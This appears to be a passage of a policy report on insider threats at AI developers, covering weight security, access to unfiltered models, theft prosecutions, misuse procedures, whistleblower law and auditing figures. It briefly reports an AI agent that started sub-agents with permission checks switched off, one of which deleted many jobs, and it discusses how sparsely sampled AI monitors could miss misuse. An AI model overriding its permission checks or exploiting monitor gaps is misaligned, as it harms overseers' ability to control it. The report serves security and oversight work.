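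*AI Security Priorities*, an agenda published in July 2026, still listed the technology as work to be done. It asked industry, government and other experts to rank possible projects by importance. They put confidential computing fourth and a "tamper-proof secure weight module", special hardware built to protect weights from theft or misuse, eighth. RAND had recommended developing similar hardware in 2024. Several of the agenda's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers. Their disclosure names recommendations that could bring it more business, but neither of these hardware projects is among them.

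Encryption in use would limit researchers' flexibility, because the hardware would run only experiments that reviewers had approved. It would also shift trust to the people who approve the code, so code would also need approval from two people. An insider with permission to query the model would still get the same answers.

### Controlling unrestricted models

Most of these steps protect the weights file. For an unrestricted model, the more immediate danger is that someone uses it as it is, so the developer has to control what people ask it and record its answers.

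Access to an unrestricted model should require an approved purpose. A tester who needs to measure a model's knowledge of viruses could get permission to test that model on that subject for two weeks. The developer can remove only the filters that would interfere with the test, so someone testing biology doesn't also get unrestricted help with hacking. In automated tests, the tester may need to see only the scores, so the dangerous answers can stay in locked storage. When the project ends, the developer can delete the unrestricted version if nobody else needs it.

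This is inconvenient for testers who explore a model freely, since they often choose their next question in response to an unexpected answer. They may need broader permission and closer supervision. A written purpose doesn't stop a dishonest tester, so logging is essential and should stay on whether or not the filters are on. Delaney and colleagues want developers to tell regulators whether they log every interaction with internal models.

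Between May 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic's filters meant to block help with biological weapons didn't run on the platforms where contractors rated and tested its models. A setting intended for internal use had disabled both the blocking and the recording of flagged messages. About 50,000 people had access, and most could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Anthropic discovered the problem in 2026 and disclosed it in its August risk report, which The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes.

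Outside companies had vetted these contractors, and had vetted many of them poorly. Anthropic wrote that a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of these companies. Afterwards, it used another AI model to search the conversations, and the model flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety tests. Staff read the remaining 62, plus a random sample of the tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

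That is reassuring about what happened, though the search depended on the AI model recognising a harmful conversation. It is less reassuring about the controls. Limiting how many people can use unrestricted models gives little protection if 50,000 others are using models without some of the usual filters and nobody has counted them. Anthropic concluded that it was now more likely to have similar problems it didn't know about.

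### Outsiders reach Mythos Preview

In April 2026 a contractor's access reportedly let outsiders use Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted because of the model's hacking ability. Bloomberg reported on 21 April that a small group in a private online forum had gained access to the model on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced its limited release. The group used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), which was relaying Bloomberg's report. The Next Web reported that the group's members shared information about unreleased AI models and proved their access with screenshots and a live demonstration.

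Fortune (2026) reported that the group guessed where to find the model using what it knew about Anthropic's past practices from an earlier leak at Mercor, an AI training company. The group had reportedly used the model regularly since finding it, but not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was "investigating a report claiming unauthorized access" through a vendor's systems, and that it had no evidence that its own systems were affected.

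Anthropic's August report probably describes the same incident, although The Next Web doesn't connect the two. After an outside tip in April, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets software use a model. They used several models outside their assigned work. The route was open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. Nobody took any weights or customer data.

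The contractors' access should have worked only for the models they had been assigned, so that guessing another model's location would not have let them use it. Capping outgoing data or letting only a few people copy weights would have made no difference in this case, because the group only needed the model's answers.

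## Detecting and punishing misuse at an AI developer

Even under strict access limits, a few people can still do harm, so a developer also has to detect misuse and respond to it. Insiders who misuse models can face long prison terms under American law, but courts have imposed much shorter ones. In two of the three best-known AI cases, the suspect also had a one-way ticket out of the country.

### What the law threatens and what courts impose

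The quickest penalty is dismissal, which the developer can impose itself. It can also sue for damages or ask a judge to stop a former employee from using what they took. Only prosecutors can seek a prison sentence. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) gives the maximum penalties for the first two crimes in this table, and Ifeng's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026) gives those for the third.

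| Federal crime | Maximum for each count |
|---|---|
| Theft of trade secrets | 10 years in prison and a $250,000 fine |
| Economic espionage | 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine |
| Secretly intercepting a conversation | 5 years in prison and a $250,000 fine |

Economic espionage, unlike theft of trade secrets, requires a connection to a foreign state, as The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* explains.

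Under federal law, information is a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable steps to protect it. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) against Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI secrets, therefore describes Google's guards, badge readers, network logs and access limits before it discusses Ding. If a developer let hundreds of people copy its weights, prosecutors might find it harder to convict one of them, so access limits also make the threat of prison more credible.

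| Offender | Offence | Prison sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding, Google engineer | Seven thefts of trade secrets about AI computing | One year minus a day |
| Anthony Levandowski, later an Uber executive | One theft of a trade secret about self-driving cars | 18 months |
| Chenguang Gong, engineer | One theft of trade secrets about missile detection | 46 months |
| Fired cloud engineer | Network intrusion and false statements | 24 months |
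| Former worker at a healthcare company | Damaging the company's computers | 18 months |

Ding faced a theoretical maximum of 70 years in prison for seven thefts. The judge also ordered two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Miller gives the fine as $2,500, but Business Today gives it as $25,000 (*Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup*, 2026). Gong, who got the longest sentence in the table, had transferred more than 3,600 files, according to the US Department of Justice.

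Five cases are too few to establish a typical sentence, but they suggest a thief should expect at most a few years in prison. For an engineer who puts the chance of conviction at one in five, the expected prison time is two years under the maximum sentence for one theft and about ten weeks under Ding's sentence. Ding's punishment was also slow. He began uploading files in May 2022, and the judge sentenced him in September 2026.

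The last two offenders in the table attacked employers they no longer worked for. The US Attorney's Office's *Disgruntled Cloud Engineer Sentenced to Two Years in Prison* (2023) describes an engineer who damaged his employer's network after it fired him. The healthcare worker used a privileged account after leaving and overwrote the personnel data of about 90 percent of current and former employees, according to the US Department of Justice. Ending people's access as soon as they leave takes almost no effort and may prevent this kind of revenge.

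### Ding's uploads at Google

Google hired Ding in 2019 to write software for its AI data centres. It restricted its most sensitive designs to employees who needed them for their work, including Ding. According to the indictment, he began copying confidential files into the Notes app on his work laptop in May 2022. He turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account, which helped him evade Google's monitoring of data transfers. By May 2023 he had uploaded more than 1,000 files. During that time, a Chinese start-up offered him a job as chief technology officer, and he soon founded his own company.

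Google noticed a problem only after Ding uploaded more files from China on 2 December 2023. An investigator spoke to him on 8 December. Ding said he wanted the files as evidence of his own work and did not intend to leave, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He didn't mention the earlier files. On 14 December he booked a one-way flight to Beijing.

Ding downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. He therefore downloaded them after the interview.

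On 29 December Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the chief executive of a start-up. It then cut off his network access, locked his laptop and searched his full history, which revealed the first uploads, made 19 months earlier. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight.

In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven counts of economic espionage. The judge threw out the espionage counts in August, finding no indication at trial that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). Ding is appealing his theft conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). The United States has also sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess,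 *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026).

### The xAI and OpenAI cases

Elon Musk's company xAI accuses one of its first engineers of stealing secrets before leaving for OpenAI. He had access to components across all of xAI's technology, according to the news site PPC Land's account of the complaint. The company alleges that he uploaded confidential files to a personal system on 25 July 2025, three days before resigning, and deleted his browser history and system logs. On the day of the upload, he received $2.2 million from a share sale that xAI had arranged, partly to keep him. A routine security review uncovered the copying on 11 August, after he had certified in writing that he had kept nothing.

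xAI sued one of its former researchers on 28 August, alleging that he stole trade secrets to take to OpenAI. The company claims he admitted the theft in writing with a criminal lawyer present, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025). At a hearing on 2 September, his lawyer conceded that the judge would issue a restraining order. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reported that he was also facing a criminal investigation. A civil suit can therefore produce an order within days, far quicker than a criminal trial.

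xAI had less success against the engineer's prospective employer. In June 2026 a judge dismissed its separate suit against OpenAI for good, ruling that asking a recruit about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder hidden in a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room, about two days after it was installed, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Forlini (2026) reported in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* that a specialised security team was sweeping the room for such devices. OpenAI said its models helped identify who had planted the recorder. The OpenAI engineer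 arrested over it in October had no authority to enter the room.

Prosecutors allege that the engineer returned on 5 October and looked behind the television, but the recorder was no longer there. OpenAI says that before it dismissed him, it suspended his network access, took his equipment and restricted where he could go in the office. If the office restriction was already in force on 5 October, it failed to keep him away from the television. But the company was coordinating with the FBI by then, and investigators may have wanted to see whether he would come back.

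OpenAI dismissed the engineer on 9 October, and the FBI arrested him the same day. Constantin (2026) reported in *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* that he had a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for 12 October and that prosecutors had not alleged that any foreign government directed him. His lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character" and said the ticket was "prepaid" (Forlini, 2026, *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'*).

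He pleaded not guilty on 6 November. According to Ifeng, the defence said that the Saudi military official who booked his wife's flight is her brother-in-law, and that she left because of a visa problem. In October, OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

| | Google (Ding) | xAI (alleged) | OpenAI (alleged) |
|---|---|---|---|
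| Authorised access | Designs for AI data centres | Components across xAI's technology | None to the conference room |
| First known act | 21 May 2022 | 25 July 2025 | About 28 September 2026 |
| Time until the employer noticed | Over 18 months | 17 days | About 2 days |
| What exposed it | New uploads from China | Routine security review | Sweep for listening devices |
| Planned departure | Flight to Beijing | Job at OpenAI | Flight to Saudi Arabia |

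### What the three cases suggest

The threat of punishment didn't deter Ding, who had signed a confidentiality agreement and taken security training. He may have expected nobody to notice, and nobody did for 18 months. If xAI's allegations are true, $7 million from share sales and a promising career didn't deter its engineer either. The OpenAI case provides little evidence about deterrence until a court decides whether the engineer planted the device.

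Narrower access might have reduced xAI's loss. Its engineer was one of about 20 early hires, and people who need broad access in a company's first days may keep it as the company grows. Tighter limits would have helped Google less, because Ding needed many of the designs for his job. Documents are also small, so a cap on outgoing data strict enough to delay the theft of weights could still let thousands of pages through. If the allegations about OpenAI's engineer are true, he entered a room without permission, so the company needed to enforce its access rule better.

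Google discovered the first uploads nine days before Ding's flight, and OpenAI found the recorder 12 days before the engineer's flight. If either company had taken two weeks longer to notice, the suspect could have been abroad before anyone was looking for him.

All three cases became public because the employer noticed something and went to the authorities or to court. Other companies may dismiss a thief quietly to avoid publicity, and some thefts are never discovered. The judge called Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. More capable thieves are less likely to appear in court records, so these cases can't show how often insiders steal or how many people the law deters.

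### A procedure for responding to misuse

A developer should write its procedure for handling suspected misuse before it has a suspect, so that staff don't have to improvise one under pressure or make exceptions for a friend. One version has six steps.

1. Log every access to sensitive models and data, and keep the log where the user can't edit it.
2. Alert a reviewer when an access breaks a rule or is unusual for that person.
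3. Ask the person about the specific access on the same day, unless the alert suggests theft or sabotage.
4. Suspend the relevant permission if the explanation is unconvincing, and all access if theft is possible.
5. Search the person's whole history, including earlier projects and personal accounts that received company files.
6. Choose the penalty from a scale that staff have already seen.

Google questioned Ding six days after the December uploads but didn't discover his earlier uploads for another three weeks. If it had searched his upload history before the interview, the investigator could have asked him about the 1,000 files instead of accepting his signed statement. The xAI engineer allegedly signed a false statement too, so a signed statement should never replace a search.

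| Incident | First response | Access during the investigation | Likely penalty if confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening another team's project out of curiosity | Message on the same day | Unchanged | Reminder, then a written warning |
| Lending a badge or login | Message and a check of how the borrower used it | Replace the badge or login | Written warning |
| Seeking dangerous help from an unrestricted model | Reviewer reads the conversation | Suspend use of the model | Dismissal, and referral to the police if a crime is likely |
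| Trying to copy weights | System blocks the transfer | Suspend everything | Dismissal and referral to prosecutors |

Lending a badge can hide an employee's absence, though it may look trivial. On three days in December 2023, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google entrance, making it appear that he was in the office when he was in China. The colleague told Google that Ding had asked for this favour. A small penalty is enough to deter someone who is only trying to be helpful, as long as the developer applies it every time.

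For minor breaches, a quick and modest response also does little harm when the alert is wrong. Suppose a developer gets 100 such alerts a month and 60 of them are false. If it sends each person a message that takes ten minutes to answer, the 60 innocent people lose ten hours in total. If it suspends everyone for two weeks, they lose 600 working days. The developer would soon stop acting on most alerts if each led to a suspension, and the penalty would become less certain. In the hospital trial, an email sent the same night was enough to stop almost all repeat offences.

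When someone tries to copy model weights, the developer should block the transfer before talking to them. Over a fast connection, the whole model could be copied out in about two hours, which is too little time to find a manager and hear an explanation. Few such copies are legitimate, and a mistaken block would delay one by perhaps a day. Warning the suspect can also backfire, as it may have done with Ding, who downloaded the stolen files after his interview. Once the system has stopped the transfer and cut off the suspect's access, the developer can safely take a few days to preserve evidence and agree with the police on when to confront the suspect.

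### Vetting and continuing checks

Vetting is meant to reduce the number of people who ever set off these alerts. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), which applies the experience of personnel security to AI systems, reports that many vetting methods have little evidence behind them. Checks before hiring also can't detect grievances that develop later. Martin and Mercer report that most known insiders became active after joining, and that deliberate infiltration is less common.

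If three in ten malicious insiders already have hostile plans when they apply, and vetting catches half of them, it stops 15 percent of malicious insiders. Vetting could also reject many honest applicants. If one applicant in 1,000 is a spy, and vetting catches half of all spies but wrongly rejects 2 percent of honest people, the company turns away about 40 honest applicants for each spy it stops. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has published reliable ones, but the ratio is a good reason to reserve intrusive vetting for the few jobs with access to model weights.

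The US government has long experience of vetting, and it still misses people. The leakers Edward Snowden and Chelsea Manning and the spies Robert Hanssen and Aldrich Ames all had security clearances. Kelly (2025), a retired FBI agent interviewed in *Control & Computer Security*, said that about four million people hold clearances and that nobody knows how well the government handles insiders compared with other countries.

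Kelly therefore recommends assuming that an insider has got through hiring and looking for later changes in behaviour. Debt, the end of a relationship or anger at an employer can turn a loyal employee into a risky one. These problems are also common, and staff will learn to hide them if the company treats each one as a security incident. Offering confidential help is likely to uncover more of them than surveillance.

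Undisclosed outside work is better evidence. Ding spent nearly five months in China from October 2022, took part in meetings to raise money for one start-up and later promoted his own at an investor conference. His contract with Google banned competing work, and he never told Google about either firm. Asking staff to declare outside jobs is therefore not enough, but a developer could search company registers and investor events for the names of the few people with the most sensitive access. xAI also ran background checks, but there was presumably nothing to find when it hired its engineer.

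### False accusations and nationality

An investigation can damage an innocent person's career even if it clears them. The developer should tell as few people as possible, keep paying anyone it suspends, show the person the evidence before deciding on a penalty, and let them appeal to someone outside the investigation. Kelly said most minor violations come from people trying to get their work done. He also thought that picking employees at random and tempting them to sell secrets would be highly unusual, and that investigators should first have grounds for suspicion.

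The Google, xAI and OpenAI cases are a poor basis for restricting people by nationality, even though the engineers in all three are foreign citizens. Three cases are too few, and the FBI treats protecting American AI from foreign rivals as a priority, so it looks hardest for foreign suspects. Hanssen and Ames were Americans. In Ding's case, the jury accepted the government's claim that he meant to benefit the Chinese state, but the judge later found the evidence insufficient.

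American law also generally forbids employers to discriminate by national origin, and the policy would be wasteful. If 1,000 of a developer's staff come from one country and one is a spy, excluding all of them loses 999 honest employees, while the foreign intelligence service can still recruit someone with another passport. Rules about conduct avoid this. Google, for instance, automatically limits network access for employees who travel to China, Iran or North Korea, whatever their citizenship.

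### Reporting a danger without stealing

Harsh rules against leaks can also frighten people out of reporting a genuine danger. A former xAI engineer claims that the company fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety concerns to its leaders, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). A court has yet to decide whether that is true, but his former colleagues may conclude before then that raising concerns is risky.

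California's SB 53, a frontier AI law that took effect in January 2026, forbids developers to punish covered employees for reporting certain dangers to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law's safety rules, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

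SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They exclude contractors and most other staff, so many of the people who used Anthropic's models without the usual biology filters would not have been protected for reporting that use. Other California law protects employees who report crimes to the government, but a dangerous practice may be legal.

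If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their punishment, SB 53 requires the company to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them anyway for legitimate reasons. A published scale of penalties and a dated log would help an honest company prove this. They would also make it harder to use a security violation as a pretext for punishing an employee who complained.

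Company rules can distinguish reporting from theft by what the person took and where it went. Federal law already provides a model by giving people immunity under trade-secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An employee who sends the attorney general ten pages of test results is reporting a danger, but uploading them to a future employer's server is theft, even if the results are alarming.

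Nobody needs a copy of the weights to report that a model is dangerous. The developer can therefore ban copying the weights without exception, and promise not to punish anyone for sending relevant documents through an approved channel. It should make that channel secure, so that a worried employee doesn't have to take files home. Some cases will remain difficult, such as when an employee goes to a newspaper after the company has ignored three internal reports. SB 53 doesn't protect that disclosure. A developer that wants to avoid such disclosures has to respond when an employee first reports a concern internally.

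### When the suspect is an executive

SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and share reports with officers and directors at least every quarter. Developers must not share a report with any officer or director it accuses.

The law doesn't settle who investigates an accused executive. A security chief who reports to the chief executive can hardly do it. Kelly suggests keeping the team that looks for insiders somewhat independent of the security department, just as companies keep audit committees separate. At an AI developer, the head of this team could report to a committee of outside directors, and only that committee could dismiss the head, cut the team's budget or close a case against an executive.

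The same committee should receive the name and reason whenever an executive waives a penalty. Otherwise a company may excuse its most valuable researchers, who often have the most access. Once those researchers notice the waivers, they will see their chance of punishment as effectively zero, however good the logs are.

Independent reporting lines also have weaknesses. Directors may owe their seats to the chief executive and depend on managers for information. At OpenAI, taking security concerns to the board did not satisfy all staff. An outside law firm can investigate more freely, but the company pays it and may keep the findings secret.

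Prosecutors are more independent, but they can act only if there is a crime. A chief executive who orders an extra copy of the weights for a favoured project may not be committing one, because the company owns the weights and the chief executive acts on its behalf. Levandowski was sentenced to 18 months in prison, fined $95,000 and ordered to pay $756,499 in restitution, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. He was punished for what he had taken from Google, not for anything he did with his authority at Uber. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he had begun the prison sentence.

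## Checking whether a developer's protection works

An outside committee can question an executive about security only if it knows what the company has promised and whether the access limits and logs work. Some promises do not cover the insiders who could do the most damage.

### What developers promise

Anthropic protects its more dangerous models under a standard called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Version 2.2 of its safety policy, from May 2025, divided insiders into two groups. A basic insider has no permanent or temporary access to systems that process model weights. A sophisticated insider has permanent access to those systems or can request temporary access.

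The word "sophisticated" is confusing because it describes a person's access rather than their skill. An engineer who can log in to a weight server counts as a sophisticated insider even if they are careless, while a brilliant hacker in the sales department counts as a basic one.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that its ASL-3 standard was aimed at "non-state actors and unsophisticated insiders". Sophisticated insiders "remain out of scope" because stopping them would take "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". Before May 2025, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to the version history published by Anthropic (2026).

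According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's second risk report, sophisticated insiders were still out of scope, and Anthropic added that no frontier developer could yet stop them. Anthropic's controls, such as two-person approval, apply to the people who work with the weights, but the company doesn't claim that these controls would stop sophisticated insiders.

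Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, recommends a much higher standard for all developers whose models can automate or dramatically speed up AI research. They should make a strong argument that even malicious insiders "with maximal levels of access" would get little help in causing a catastrophe. This would probably require controls on everyone "up to and including the company's CEO". Anthropic writes that it can't commit to following this industry-wide recommendation alone.

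Anthropic plans to log all its critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for security threats, including worrying behaviour by staff. It calls this "eyes on everything". In an amended securities filing in November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold for automated research, based on expected rather than observed progress. The recommendation on insiders therefore applies now, though nothing forces the company to meet it.

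OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 calls for safeguards that withstand "malicious actors (either internal or external)", as quoted by Delaney and colleagues. That wording includes insiders at every level of access. The passage they quote from Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 concerns models that might undermine human control, not dishonest employees. In Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which recognise the threat from insiders. All of this wording is too general for an outsider to check whether the companies comply.

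### The dispute over Anthropic's standard

While version 2.2 was in force, a critic argued online that Anthropic was breaking its own standard. The standard promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams, but Anthropic runs its models on servers owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The critic argued that if an executive at one of those companies approved a theft, a team could get physical access to the machines and would need only moderate skill to extract the weights. The critic thought such a theft unlikely, estimating about a 6 percent chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. But the standard promised protection against such teams whether or not they were likely to try.

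An Anthropic employee replied that people at the cloud companies could count as sophisticated insiders, which would put them outside the standard. The critic objected that everyone they had asked took "insiders" to mean people who work at Anthropic. The employee then said they had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights, and didn't know why the policy referred to systems instead.

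That explanation supported the critic's argument, because the standard would then cover a data-centre technician who can touch a machine but has no permission to read the weights, and Anthropic would need to be well protected against them. The employee believed it was, but admitted not knowing all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls. Another participant pointed out that Amazon designs its servers so that its own staff can't read customers' data, and that the security firm NCC Group had found no gaps in the design. The critic answered that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have often defeated such protections.

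The critic was right that the wording was unclear, but didn't show that anyone could extract the weights. The critic estimated that the broad definition covers 2,000 to 3,000 people and the narrow one 50 to 100. The employee promised to argue for a clearer version, but in February 2026 Anthropic still defined sophisticated insiders by their access to "systems that process model weights".

### What the law requires

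California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including those from using their models internally. The framework must also describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by people inside or outside the company. New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same text, according to Delaney and colleagues. Developers must also report on the risks of internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

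A duty to publish a plan is much weaker than a minimum standard. Delaney and colleagues point out that developers have to follow their plans, but neither law sets a minimum for what a plan must contain. A developer that lets 500 people copy its weights might comply by describing its controls honestly. One that promises to limit access to 20 people but gives it to 30 might break the law, although its weights are much safer. This gives companies a good reason to keep their promises vague.

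Delaney and colleagues note that SB 53 also gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or one day if somebody could soon be killed or badly hurt. But theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. A developer that discovers a theft before anyone has used the stolen weights may therefore have no duty to report it under this provision.

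The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to a minimum standard. Companies that sign it agree to "protect against insider threats", including models that copy themselves to outside systems or commit sabotage, and must describe all their security measures to the EU's AI Office. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the provision on insiders. A regulator needs figures as well as a description to judge whether the measures work.

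### A checklist for insider protection

Delaney and colleagues list evidence that a developer could give regulators, and most of it should already be in the developer's permission system and logs. The first five rows of the table come from their list. The last three would help a regulator see whether staff follow the limits.

| Figure | What to count | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| People at each access level | Employees and contractors who can query, fine-tune or copy each model, including retired ones | It leaves out systems nobody thought to check |
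| Users of unrestricted models | Everyone who can use a version with reduced refusals or filters | It misses people whose filters are off by mistake |
| Logging coverage | Share of use that the company records, and share that it reviews | A complete log may go unread |
| Security violations | Every breach of the rules, malicious or not | Zero may mean nobody looked |
| Tests that simulate an insider | Attempts, successes and the testers' access | Testers may have less access than real staff |
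| Override rate | Share of accesses that bypass a limit, sorted by task | It falls if everyone gets standing access |
| Time from act to detection | Days from the first improper act to the first alert | It leaves out acts nobody has detected |
| Share of approvals refused | Refusals of real requests and of planted bad ones | Few refusals may mean good requests or careless approvers |

Anthropic's own reports show how a developer can miss people when counting who has access. Its February 2026 report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", as quoted by The Next Web. About 50,000 contractors were using models on those platforms without the usual biology filters. Anthropic later raised its estimate of the February risk from very low to low.

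Logging coverage can also sound better than it is. In February, an AI supervisor at Anthropic checked at least 10 percent of the code edits and commands from AI agents working for more than 90 percent of its employees. The supervisor raised about 10,000 alerts a week. Software filtered and summarised them, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. By August, about 50 cases a week went to people for review, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. At that point, the monitors covered all of some kinds of traffic but only 0.2 percent of others.

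These monitors look for misbehaving AI agents, so they might not recognise a dishonest employee. Even a monitor that did would rarely catch one at the lowest sampling rates. Suppose an insider sends 50 dangerous requests through a channel where the monitor checks a random 0.2 percent. The chance that it checks at least one is

1 − 0.998^50 = 0.095,

or about 10 percent. The insider could send almost 350 requests before the chance reached one in two.

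The August report describes an incident involving an employee whose AI use Anthropic wasn't logging. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs had disappeared, but without a log it could miss someone who only copied files, since nothing would be missing.

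Tests can understate an insider's chances of success. If testers try to steal the weights ten times and always fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 26 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The testers also have to try as hard as a real thief. In one test, Anthropic altered five real agent sessions to include harmful actions, and its supervisor caught all five. But the testers didn't keep adjusting the actions until one got past the supervisor, as a patient insider would.

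The time to detection depends on which act it is measured from. Google interviewed Linwei Ding six days after his uploads from China, but more than 18 months after his first upload. A developer's average may also rise when it searches its old logs more thoroughly, because it finds older cases. Regulators should therefore ask for the date of each act as well as the average, so that they don't penalize developers for searching more thoroughly.

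A low refusal rate is hard to interpret on its own. If approvers refuse none of 100 requests, all 100 may have been reasonable. Planting bad requests helps because the developer knows in advance that approvers should refuse them.

### A developer that looks safe on paper

Suppose a fictional developer called Northlake gives a regulator the figures in the middle column for one three-month period. The last column shows what the regulator would find in the logs.

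| Figure | Northlake's report | What the logs add |
|---|---|---|
| People with permission to copy weights | 18 | Another 128 can copy them with an override |
| Two-person approval | Required for copying | 100 of 400 copies had it, and 300 used an override |
| Logging coverage | 100% | Reviewers read 15 of the 300 override entries |
| Security violations | 3, all minor | All were lost badges that staff reported themselves |
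| Median time to detection | 1 day | Based only on the three badges |
| Approvals refused | 0 of 100 | Approvers also passed 4 of 5 planted bad requests |
| Insider tests | 0 of 4 succeeded | No tester had permission to use the override |

Northlake's figures are all accurate in a narrow sense, but three-quarters of its copies bypassed the main control. In fact, 146 people can copy the weights, about eight times the reported figure. If each has a 0.1 percent chance of attempting a theft in a year, as in the earlier model, the expected number of attempts rises from 0.018 to 0.146 a year.

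A thief among them would also be hard to notice. Engineers used 210 of the 300 overrides to debug failed training runs and 60 to meet deadlines for testing models. Another 24 had vague reasons, and only six were for outages. A thief who wrote "debugging" would be hidden among 210 similar entries, and reviewers choosing at random would have a 5 percent chance of reading that entry.

As in the Norwegian hospitals, the overrides show which work the rules don't fit. Northlake could build a tool that lets engineers debug a model on the central server, which would remove the reason for 210 copies. It could schedule approvals for the testing team and remove another 60. That would leave 30 entries. Reviewers would cover half of them by still reading 15, and could probably find time for the rest. After that, Northlake could limit the override to whichever engineer is on call.

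Northlake should build the tool before it bans overrides, or engineers may start keeping unofficial copies. Punishing the people who used the override would be unfair, since nearly all of them were presumably doing their jobs.

A regulator could have found the problem by asking Northlake for two numbers that its written policy could not have contained: how many times anyone copied the weights last quarter, and how many of those copies had two approvals.

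### What to publish and what to keep secret

A detailed account of a company's defences would help a thief. Delaney and colleagues therefore recommend that developers send their evidence on insiders to regulators in a confidential annex, and publish more of what they know about misbehaving AI. They note that, for the same reason, companies rarely publish the results of penetration tests, in which hired hackers attack a system.

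Secrecy also makes it easy to hide weak protection. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists ten controls on Anthropic's model weights, including limits on outgoing data and two-person approval. According to the report, the public version leaves out caveats on six of them, and it doesn't identify which six. A reader can't tell whether a missing caveat concerns a trivial exception or a way for an administrator to approve their own request.

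Anthropic's policy is to share the full report with at least 200 employees. This helps accountability because staff can object if the public version is misleading. But it also gives at least 200 potential insider threats details of weaknesses the company hides from everyone else. The most sensitive details about weight security probably belong in a separate document shared with far fewer people.

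Many of the figures in the checklist would be safe to publish. A spy learns little from the number of people who can copy the weights or the share of copies that used an override, but the name of a server with no limit on outgoing data is much more useful. A developer could publish the totals and give the regulator the details, along with an explanation of anything it leaves out.

An executive shouldn't have the last word on whether the controls on executives work. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. In most cases, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, receive the report afterwards. The same policy recommends that the industry eventually restrict chief executives as possible insiders.

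### What outside reviewers have been able to check

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models and their risks, has done most of the outside checking so far. Its reviews have concerned AI agents that misbehave on their own, so they are at best indirect evidence about human insiders.

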